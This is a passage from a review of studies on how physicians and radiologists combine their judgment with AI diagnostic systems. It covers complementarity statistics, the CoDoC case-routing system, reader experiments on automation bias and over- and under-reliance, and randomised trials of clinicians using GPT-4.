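Only the physician listed the right answer in 10% of cases (the opportunity), only the model did in 25% (the risk), and at least one of them did in 76% (the oracle ceiling). Physicians were right in 51% of all cases but in only 30% of the cases this model missed, so hard cases were hard for both. Kappa is about 0.3, and nearly the same for the weakest model. A weaker model leaves more for the physician to correct (about 20% of cases for the weakest), mainly because it makes more errors.

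Groups of five physicians did much better, giving the correct diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model missed. The models gave the correct diagnosis in only 17% to 32% of the cases that such a group missed. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they tended to give different diagnoses, whereas two models more often gave the same wrong one. Combining physicians' and models' answers therefore spread the points for wrong answers over many conditions, while the points for the correct diagnosis added up.

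Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as a probable upper bound for ordinary practice. Editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, which may have left out both routine complaints and the very rarest diseases. Physicians failed to list the right diagnosis half the time, so these were unusual cases, and easier ones would leave fewer errors to correct.

### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since early 2024, and physicians may now have less to add. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Polish physicians with five AI systems on 150 invented primary-care patients. The physicians and AI systems had to question the patients before giving a diagnosis. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 57% of cases. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus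 5 and GPT-5.6, scored between 67% and 79%, and Doctorina, a medical system made by the company behind the study, scored 82%.

All five AI systems missed the same eight cases, and on seven of those, every physician who saw the case also missed it. If the physicians' errors were unrelated to the AI systems' errors, we would expect this on three or four cases at most. Eight cases is a small sample, and the answer key may be wrong where everyone disagrees with it. Still, we would expect this result if the remaining errors of good models are mostly on cases that people also get wrong.

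Doctorina missed 27 cases, and at least one of the four other models was right on 19 of them. No single model came close to 19, and Kimi K3, the most accurate of the four, was right on 12. Some of this variation is chance. When Nkansah and colleagues ran Doctorina a second time on the same patients, kappa between the two runs was only 0.52, so running the same system again can fairly often correct a miss. A low kappa between a physician and an AI is therefore weak evidence that they reason differently.

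Running several AI systems is a poor substitute for consulting a clinician when the systems make the same errors. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients, and all seven failed on 11. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems picked the same wrong option. No system expressed doubt about any case it failed. Agreement among most AI systems can therefore be weak evidence on difficult cases, where a second opinion matters most. The cases were selected for difficulty, so the failure rates don't measure performance on routine work.

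The errors that physicians catch and models miss seem to require connecting facts that lie far apart. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), physicians and models looked for mistakes in clinical notes. Physicians consistently flagged notes in which one statement subtly contradicted the cause or effect of another, such as a treatment that did not fit earlier measurements of the patient's circulation. Models often missed these contradictions, but did well at recognising classic patterns and replacing a wrong diagnosis with the right one. The gap may not last, since OpenAI's o1-mini missed the unsuitable treatment but GPT-4.1 caught it after seeing similar examples.

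### CoDoC, an early routing system

Routing, unlike pooling, spares clinicians from reading every case. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built a routing system called CoDoC, described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). It works with any finished AI system that gives each image a score, without changing that system.

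CoDoC learns from past cases that have an AI score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. For each level of the score, it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right, separately for patients with and without the disease. It then sends new cases with that score to whichever did better. The hospital chooses how heavily to weigh missed disease against false alarms. Few past cases involve disease, so an estimate based on one score alone would be unreliable. CoDoC therefore smooths each estimate using cases with similar scores.

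The researchers tested CoDoC on archived mammograms. In Britain, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements, while the American clinics used one reader. The table gives sensitivity and specificity, the share of women without cancer who are correctly cleared. The British rows show two settings of CoDoC, one tuned for sensitivity and the other for specificity.

| | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
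|---|---|---|---|
| **UK, double reading:** tuned for sensitivity | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 95.1% |
| tuned for specificity | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| **US, single reading** | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |

*Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.*

When tuned for specificity, CoDoC did at least as well as both the clinicians and the AI on both measures, which meets the usual definition of complementarity. It would also have cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. When tuned for sensitivity, it would find about 14 more cancers but raise about 250 more false alarms among about 25,900 women, 414 of whom had cancer. The researchers count its specificity in this setting as no worse than the clinicians', within a margin of five percentage points. The American result is based on only about 30 cancers.

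The most informative test used chest X-rays from almost 24,000 people in Bangladesh, which five commercial AI systems and a group of radiologists had read for tuberculosis. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems but did not improve the two most accurate. Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better rule could have helped those two. They allowed the rule to divide the AI scores into as many as ten bands and trained it on the same cases used to evaluate it. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the two systems. Radiologists may still have been right on some of the cases those systems got wrong, but the scores could not be used to identify which ones.

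CoDoC's gains held up for British readers whose work it had not trained on. They also held up at an American clinic that was new to the AI, after CoDoC had retrained on local cases. For women over 70, the AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did. CoDoC sent more of these women's cases to the radiologists, although age was not one of its inputs, but it still did not match the radiologists' specificity.

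*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later, similar system that routes scans of patients with liver scarring between AI and radiologists. Radiologists were better at recognising advanced scarring, and the AI was better at early scarring. The combined system reduced the need for a radiologist by 74% to 92%. Its score for ranking patients by severity, where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 on scans from the original source and 0.87 and 0.86 on two outside sets. Researchers have also tried routing based on judgements about whether an AI's output is safe.

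All the CoDoC results are simulations on old records, and Google DeepMind (2023), which helped to develop CoDoC, described the medical settings as hypothetical. The clinicians in those records did not know that an AI would handle the easy cases and leave them the rest. The delegation policy estimated by Agarwal and colleagues goes further, because it draws on how radiologists behaved when they saw an AI's predictions.

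### When people see the AI's answer

The clinicians whose answers these studies combined had not seen the AI's advice. The calculations are therefore a reasonable forecast for a clinic where the clinician and the AI answer separately, but a poor one where the clinician sees the AI's answer, which may change the clinician's errors for better or worse. The AI's errors can also change if it sees the clinician's answer first. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a language model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

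*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgment across ten datasets, four of them medical and the rest covering tasks such as spotting fake videos. Each dataset included answers from people working alone and from people who had seen the AI's advice. The researchers used the unaided answers to calculate how a simple procedure would have scored. In this procedure, a person and the AI answer separately, their answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. It scored higher than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it took more labour because 22% to 49% of cases needed the second person.

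The tie-break did better overall because people who saw the AI's advice rarely changed their minds, and the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was right and the person had first disagreed, the person switched only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker rejected the AI's error only 47% of the time, because people working alone tend to err on the same cases as the AI. Where the AI's errors are rare but dangerous, a hospital might reasonably prefer to show people the AI's advice, since that catches more of those errors.

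In the 1,000-case example, these rates give 83.4% accuracy for a clinician who sees the AI's advice and 86.2% for the tie-break, compared with 87% for the AI alone.

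## Reader experiments in radiology

In a reader experiment, radiologists interpret archived scans with and without an AI's output, and researchers score both sets of readings against a reference standard. This measures how the AI's output affects radiologists' accuracy when they combine it with their own judgment. Simulations like CoDoC's instead calculate how accurate a good rule for combining two separate opinions could be.

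### A chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They diagnosed patients from a pool of 324 past cases at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 research model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It takes only the image as input and gives a probability for each possible finding.

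In the experiment, each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and some with both. For each finding, the radiologist used a slider to give a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity, which is a cloudy area in the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

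Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in three versions, so that the weakness of one would not decide the result:

| Radiologists | What each of them read | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 patients, 15 with each combination of information | Nobody sees a patient twice | No direct comparison of one radiologist's readings of one patient |
| 33 | 60 patients, each with all four combinations, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Compares the same radiologist on the same patient | Radiologists might remember a case |
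| 35 | 50 patients without the AI, then the same 50 with it | Memory of the AI's answer cannot affect the unaided reading | The effect of the AI is mixed with that of a second look |

The three versions gave similar results. In the version with repeated sessions, radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. That suggests the two weeks between sessions were long enough for them to forget the prediction.

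Most chest findings have no definitive test, so a panel of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, set the reference standard. Each specialist gave a probability for every finding after seeing the X-ray and the history, and a finding counted as present if their average was above 50%. By this standard, the AI's AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. But the ranking depends heavily on who sets the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues instead scored each radiologist against the average of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of them.

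Radiologists who saw only the X-ray gave probabilities that differed from the panel's verdict by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The clinical history reduced this error by 0.9 points, or 4%. The AI's predictions increased it by 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This result is much less sensitive to the choice of standard than the ranking. Under the alternative standards that Agarwal and colleagues tried, the effect of adding the AI to the X-ray ranged from a 0.6-point reduction in error to a 1.9-point increase.

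When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's fell from about 21 points to 17, and they took about 4% longer per patient, so they did not simply ignore the AI. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Complementarity was therefore possible, but the radiologists did not achieve it.

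### Why the average gain was zero

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a finding a very low probability and did harm when the probability was intermediate. They also tended to help radiologists who had been unsure and to harm those who had been confident that the finding was absent.

Extra information cannot make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so the radiologists must have combined it badly with their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how they combined the two, using cases that the same radiologist had read with and without the AI. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's a weight of 0.26, when the ideal weight for each was 1, and they double-counted information from the X-ray that was reflected in both.

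The uncertain predictions show how this does damage. The findings were present in only about 15% of cases, so an AI probability of 30% or 40% looks like evidence of disease. On average, radiologists who saw such a prediction raised their own probabilities, but an ideal reasoner who accounted for what the radiologist had already seen in the image would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen if the radiologist treated the AI's evidence as independent:

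| Treating the AI's evidence as independent would move the radiologist | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change for an ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| in the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

Weighting the rows by their shares gives an actual change of about +0.2 points, compared with almost −8 for the ideal reasoner. Some of the ideal reasoner's change would come from correcting errors in the radiologists' own probabilities rather than from the AI.

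The finding that radiologists double-count evidence is more robust than the estimated weights. After Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities for poor calibration, the double-counting model still fitted best, but the weights were 0.64 for the radiologists' own evidence and 0.60 for the AI's. These weights imply that radiologists underweight both sources and favour their own only slightly.

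### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to work out how best to divide airspace opacity cases among the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10. They estimated from the radiologists' treatment decisions that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding.

The best division of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a miss. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. Even if a miss is extremely expensive, radiologists should take part in only about 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. This is because the AI's predictions help radiologists when it is confident that the finding is absent, but the AI alone does better than radiologists who see them, and when the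 AI is uncertain, radiologists outperform it and do best without seeing its prediction.

In theory, dividing cases between radiologists and AI brings substantial gains. An unaided radiologist makes errors equivalent to about 12.4 misses per 100 cases. The division that minimises errors lowers that figure and saves $4.90 of the $10 spent on each reading. It never shows radiologists the AI's prediction, because they update on it poorly. If radiologists were ideal reasoners and a miss cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone and radiologists would see its prediction in all the others.

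Nobody has tested this division on new patients, and it handles only one finding at a time. A chest X-ray report covers many findings, so a radiologist who leaves airspace opacity to the AI may still have to open the image to look for a fracture. As with CoDoC, radiologists might read differently once the AI took the easy cases. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their advice that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI" is best taken as a reason to test routing against assistance. They leave open whether the advice applies to generative AI.

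### Which radiologists benefit

About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it, so a hospital might hope to give the AI only to those who benefit. A 2024 analysis in *Nature Medicine*, by a team that included Agarwal and his three co-authors, looked for ways to identify them. It used data on 140 radiologists from the same experiment, so it does not independently confirm that experiment's findings.

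Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Weaker radiologists also did not clearly gain more than stronger ones. They seemed to gain more when the researchers measured unaided skill and the effect of the AI on the same patients. But a radiologist who happens to misread several cases without the AI will probably do better on those cases the next time, with or without help, so the AI can appear to have helped a weak radiologist. When the researchers measured unaided skill on one set of patients and the effect of the AI on another, the clear relationship disappeared.

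The same statistical effect may exaggerate some of the contrasts that Agarwal and colleagues found. The comparison of sure with unsure radiologists and the table of three groups both sort readings by the radiologist's unaided answer, and a more typical second reading would tend to follow an unusual first one. The comparison of confident with uncertain AI predictions is more reliable because it does not have this problem.

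The AI's accuracy on the case mattered far more than the radiologist's background. Seeing the AI's probability reduced radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points when it was within 20 points of the truth, but increased their error by 17 points when it was more than 80 points off. Predictions that were too high also did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. A hospital can't use these results to identify the risky cases in advance, since nobody knows the AI's error on a new patient.

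Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who better judged their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This trait may therefore help predict who benefits. The result fits the theory, because deciding when to overrule an AI requires judging one's own reliability as well as the AI's. Without such a predictor, a hospital would have to test its radiologists with and without the system to find out who benefits.

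### Wrong advice and missing prompts

The errors in the chest X-ray experiment were CheXpert's own mistakes. Other researchers choose the errors so they can see more clearly how readers respond.

In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The "AI" that suggested a rating was a pretence. As Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes, its first 10 suggestions were all correct, to win the readers' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the readers chose the correct rating:

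| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers were roughly twice as likely as the least experienced to rate a mammogram correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but they still rated fewer than half of these mammograms correctly. Every reading in the experiment came with advice, so the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. Readers working alone would probably have scored in between.

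Readers may be just as susceptible to bad advice from people. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Dratsch and colleagues studied suggestions that readers could see and then accept or reject, but an AI that marks suspicious areas can also mislead readers by marking nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested this in *Automation bias in action* (2026), using a commercial system made by Lunit, and published the full study in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, and then the same 60 with it six weeks later. Cameras tracked their eyes. The system marked any area that it scored at least 10 out of 100 for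 suspicion. The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes in the test set: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 false alarms, along with 26 cancers it had found and 6 mammograms it had correctly cleared.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader thus caught about 10 of the AI's misses when working alone, but only 5 or 6 when using the AI. With the AI, the readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second (0.44 compared with 0.47), which suggests that they searched a little less thoroughly when the AI had marked nothing important.

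False alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The low starting figure means these mammograms looked suspicious to people as well as to the AI. Specificity may have risen because a low suspicion score reassures readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram on which the AI had marked areas with scores of 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but two did with AI.

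The order of the readings could also explain both results. The readings with AI always came second, and if readers had become more reluctant to recall women by then, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms whatever the AI did. The eye-tracking data give some evidence against this, because Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the way readers looked at the images changed only on cases the AI had got wrong. But the changes were small, and a study in which half the readers started with AI would be a better test.

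Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. But a more sensitive setting usually produces more marks, and readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none. For this reason, the researchers warn against adding marks.

It is also unclear how far readers in other fields can dismiss false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) on brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers correctly called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The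 AI's errors therefore didn't lower the experts' score in this study, whereas they did in Dratsch's. This may be because some of the false aneurysms were normal variants in artery shape, which a specialist can recognise, while a choice between neighbouring BI-RADS ratings leaves more room for doubt.

Radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong advice on mammograms in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. Rates of over-reliance vary widely, so no single rate applies across tasks.

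The habits that do harm in these experiments can be useful when the AI is right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) also tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they were more accurate. HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography* reports that 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and that AUROC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. Looking less at the unmarked parts of an image saves effort when the marks are in the right place, but can lead radiologists to miss cancers when they are not.

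### Showing radiologists their own record

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, tested whether radiologists use AI better when they know how their performance compares with the AI's. The radiologists read MRI scans of the prostate, which even experienced radiologists find hard to read. The reference standard was biopsy results rather than the opinions of a panel.

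In the first part, eight radiologists each diagnosed 75 patients, saw the AI's diagnosis and any tumour it had outlined, and then gave a final answer. At least 30 days later, each received a personal report of their accuracy, sensitivity and specificity with and without the AI, alongside the AI's own. The report also showed how often they had changed their mind after seeing the AI's answer, and how many of those changes had been right. After answering a required question about the report, they diagnosed 100 patients, 50 of them from the first part, and this time saw the AI's answer from the start.

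With the AI's help, the radiologists did better than they had alone but not better than the AI alone, which is augmentation without complementarity. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to under-reliance. The AI's AUROC was 0.73 on the first set of patients and 0.79 on the second, which should have left many errors for the radiologists to correct. But they rejected too many of its correct answers for their corrections to raise their performance above the AI's.

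In the second part, the radiologists followed the AI more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. With only eight participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also changed both the personal report and the timing of the AI's answer, so it cannot separate their effects. Still, the report plausibly did little to improve accuracy, because a radiologist who learns that the AI is more accurate overall has a reason to follow it more often but no new way to tell which of its answers are wrong.

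A majority vote among the assisted radiologists beat the AI alone. Different radiologists presumably rejected the AI's correct answers on different patients, so the vote cancelled out many individual mistakes. This is complementarity, but it requires several specialists to read every scan.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance in the same reader

Chen and colleagues found that radiologists follow AI too little, while Dratsch and colleagues and Taib and colleagues found that they follow it too much. Much of the apparent conflict comes from which cases researchers choose to test. In a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, radiology societies warn of both automation bias and its opposite, "algorithmic aversion".

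Consider again the clinician and the AI in the 1,000-case example, who disagree on 210 cases. Suppose the clinician can't tell who is right, and simply adopts the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements. The AI is right in 140 of them, so the clinician corrects 56 errors. The clinician is right in the other 70, and abandons 28 correct answers. What a researcher concludes depends on which cases are in the test:

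| Cases in the test | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 130 that the AI gets wrong | 54% | 32% | Over-reliance |
| The 870 that the AI gets right | 84% | 90% | AI helps, but clinicians still reject it too often |
| All 1,000 | 80% | 83% | Augmentation, but below the AI's 87% |

The top row looks much like Taib and colleagues' result for missed cancers, and the bottom row looks much like the prostate study's result. The same habit produces both, and it is a bad one because the clinician follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong.

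The results depend on how readers receive advice as well as on the choice of cases. In the first part of the prostate study, radiologists committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so they had their own diagnosis to defend. Those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had just seen the AI give ten correct answers in a row. The readers whom Taib and colleagues studied often had no explicit advice to dispute. When an AI misses a cancer and marks nothing, even a radiologist who distrusts it will find the cancer only by searching as carefully as before. Radiologists may therefore give too little weight to an AI's explicit advice and still rely too much on the absence of marks.

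In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, but its uncertain predictions still misled them. A study that measured only how often they adopted the AI's answer would have missed the double counting.

### How far the experiments resemble practice

Researchers fill test sets with cancers and AI errors because a natural sample would contain too few of either. The AI in the July 2026 study had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy women. In the cancer-enriched screening cohort described earlier, an AI missed only 8 of 95 cancers. Assistance in the July 2026 experiment lowered radiologists' sensitivity by 32 percentage points on the cancers that the AI missed. If the same drop occurred with an AI that missed 8 in 95, overall sensitivity would fall by only about 2.7 points, and a gain of 3 points on the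 other cancers would make up for it. The experiment therefore indicates roughly how much radiologists' reading of a case suffers when the AI misses the cancer, but not whether the software does more harm than good.

The harm per error may differ in practice. Readers who use a system that is nearly always right may have less reason to stay alert than readers who meet an error in almost every second case. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of representative cases.

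Cancer is also far more common in experiments than in screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half had cancer, whereas about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have it. People miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer, according to the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Radiologists may therefore be less sensitive in a screening clinic than in an experiment. AI could lower their sensitivity further when it marks nothing, or restore some of their vigilance when it marks something.

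When researchers simulate an AI, they choose which suggestions are wrong, whereas a real system's errors are often caused by features of the image, such as a chest drain or a faint lesion. Simulated errors may therefore be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The studies by Agarwal, Chen and Taib and their colleagues avoid this problem by using the output of real systems, although one of these, CheXpert, is now old. A newer AI would make fewer errors, and probably different ones.

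Finally, no patient depends on these readings, so radiologists may try less hard than they do at work. The best evidence against this concern comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who offered some randomly chosen radiologists a chance to win $120 for accurate answers. The offer made no significant difference to accuracy or to the effect of the AI. The study's participants were also about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients. Low effort is therefore unlikely to explain why the AI brought no gain. Lack of practice with the system is harder to rule out. The radiologists saw 50 examples of CheXpert's predictions before they began, but they never learned how their own cases had turned out. Months of use with such feedback could teach radiologists where a system tends to fail, while without it they might get used to agreeing with the system.

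## Randomised trials of physicians using language models

Two physicians who consult a language model about the same patient can get different advice because each chooses what to ask, whereas every radiologist who read a given X-ray with CheXpert saw the same AI output. The advice is also a written argument rather than a probability or a mark on an image. In most trials of these models, physicians answer questions about written cases, some with a model and some without, and experts grade the answers without knowing which physicians had the model.

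### GPT-4 as a diagnostic aid

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians, about half of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six cases. A randomly chosen half of the physicians could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual references, such as Google and the medical encyclopedia UpToDate, while the others had only the usual references. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

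For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests. Of the 19 points, 15 were for the three diagnoses and the findings for and against them, and only 4 were for the final diagnosis and the next steps.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. The researchers also ran the six cases through GPT-4 alone, three times each, and its median score was 92%. After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, but the confidence interval is wide (2 to 30) because there were so few answers.

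The physicians may not have seen answers as good as those that scored 92%, because they and the researchers used GPT-4 differently. The researchers refined their prompt (the text they entered into the model) over several rounds, following published advice on how to word one, and entered it with the whole case and all the questions. The physicians had no training in prompting and could use the chatbot however they liked. All 22 whose transcripts survived did use it, but a physician who asked only about one odd laboratory result would not have seen an answer like the one the researchers got.

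The physicians may therefore have got worse answers out of GPT-4, or got good answers and discounted them, as the radiologists in the prostate study did. Better prompts would solve only the first problem. Sánchez points out that the trial tested neither explanation. Physicians who already used language models more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4 and the rest gained nothing, but the groups were too small to show that practice made the difference.

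### Decisions with no single right answer

The same group ran a second trial at about the same time, on deciding what to do for a patient rather than diagnosis. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) first reported it in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. One question concerned a lump found by chance in a patient's lung. The best course might be an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to return for follow-up, or repeated scans for one who does not have long to live.

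For each of the five cases, a panel of five experts listed all the answers they considered reasonable, and each answer on the list earned points. Nobody could be expected to give them all, so 40% is not a poor score. The 46 physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and the 46 without it averaged 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%.

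The assisted physicians thus roughly matched GPT-4 alone, which is augmentation without complementarity. The data are compatible with the physicians being anywhere from 9 points worse than the model to 7 points better. GPT-4 alone also had a much smaller lead over unaided physicians than in the diagnostic trial, so the assisted physicians needed a smaller improvement to match it.

The second trial included some diagnostic questions, and GPT-4 raised scores by 12.1 points on those, compared with 6.1 on management decisions. This gives little support to the idea that GPT-4 helps more with treatment plans than with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, lists other differences between the trials that could explain the results, including the information available to the physicians, how they interacted with the model, and the scoring.

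The second trial's scoring is a particular concern because it did not penalise wrong answers. A longer answer therefore had more chances to earn points, and language models write at length. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians with GPT-4 may have scored higher simply because they wrote more. These physicians also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and the extra thought could explain some of the gain.

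### Two opinions and a synthesis

In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave a version of GPT-4 detailed standing instructions, so clinicians could paste in the case without having to work out a prompt. The trial had 70 new participants and used the same six cases and 19-point scoring as the first trial by Goh and colleagues.

In the AI-first group, 27 clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 clinicians first answered alone with their usual references. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's opinion, and kept or revised their answers.

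The AI also produced a synthesis of the two opinions, a table that listed each diagnosis under consideration, whether it came from the clinician, the AI or both, and a short critique of the evidence for and against it. The table was meant to make agreements and disagreements easy to see, and clinicians could then question the AI about any of them. The synthesis appeared automatically in the AI-second group and was optional in the AI-first group.

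The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using only their usual references. Everett and colleagues report the AI's own score as 90% in their summary and 87% in their results. The 90% appears to be a rounded median (89.5% elsewhere in the paper), so 87% is the better comparison with the clinicians' mean scores. The differences between the AI alone and the assisted clinicians were not statistically significant.

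The 75% is the average for the AI-second group's first answers, not for a separate group of clinicians. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore includes anything those clinicians would have gained from a second look at the case. They may also have put less effort into answers they knew they could revise.

Everett and colleagues credit their tailored system for the improvement on the earlier trial, in which ordinary ChatGPT made little difference. That is plausible, but no group in their trial used ordinary ChatGPT, and their participants had more experience with AI. The synthesis may not have caused the improvement, since the clinicians for whom it was optional did at least as well overall and scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. A simpler explanation is that every clinician in their trial received a full answer to the full case, which many in the earlier trial may never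 have asked for.

The advice also lowered some scores. In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after the clinician read the AI's opinion, and fell in 12.

The AI's opinion also moved towards the clinician's. Its instructions were to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answer, but it had already received both. In the 58 cases mentioned earlier, it was far more likely to list all of the clinician's diagnoses when it had seen them. It also repeated all of the clinician's suggested next steps in 52% of cases when it answered second and 24% when it answered first. A clinician who treats this agreement as confirmation is counting their own opinion twice. Software could prevent the AI from being influenced by withholding the clinician's answer until the AI has finished its own, which should be more reliable than telling the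 AI to ignore it.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

If physicians use language models badly because nobody has taught them how, training should help. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and his colleagues have run trials in Pakistan with physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in prompting these models and checking their answers.

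In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians trained to use LLMs diagnosed up to six written cases in 75 minutes. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%. This gain is far larger than in the American trials, perhaps partly because the unaided scores were much lower. GPT-4o alone still scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the assisted physicians.

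LUMS reports that physicians outscored GPT-4o in 31% of cases, where it seemed to have missed warning signs or relevant facts about the patient's circumstances. So the physicians had something to add, but they lost more in the other cases. LUMS also concludes that training is essential for using AI safely, but the trial can't show that because both groups had the same training.

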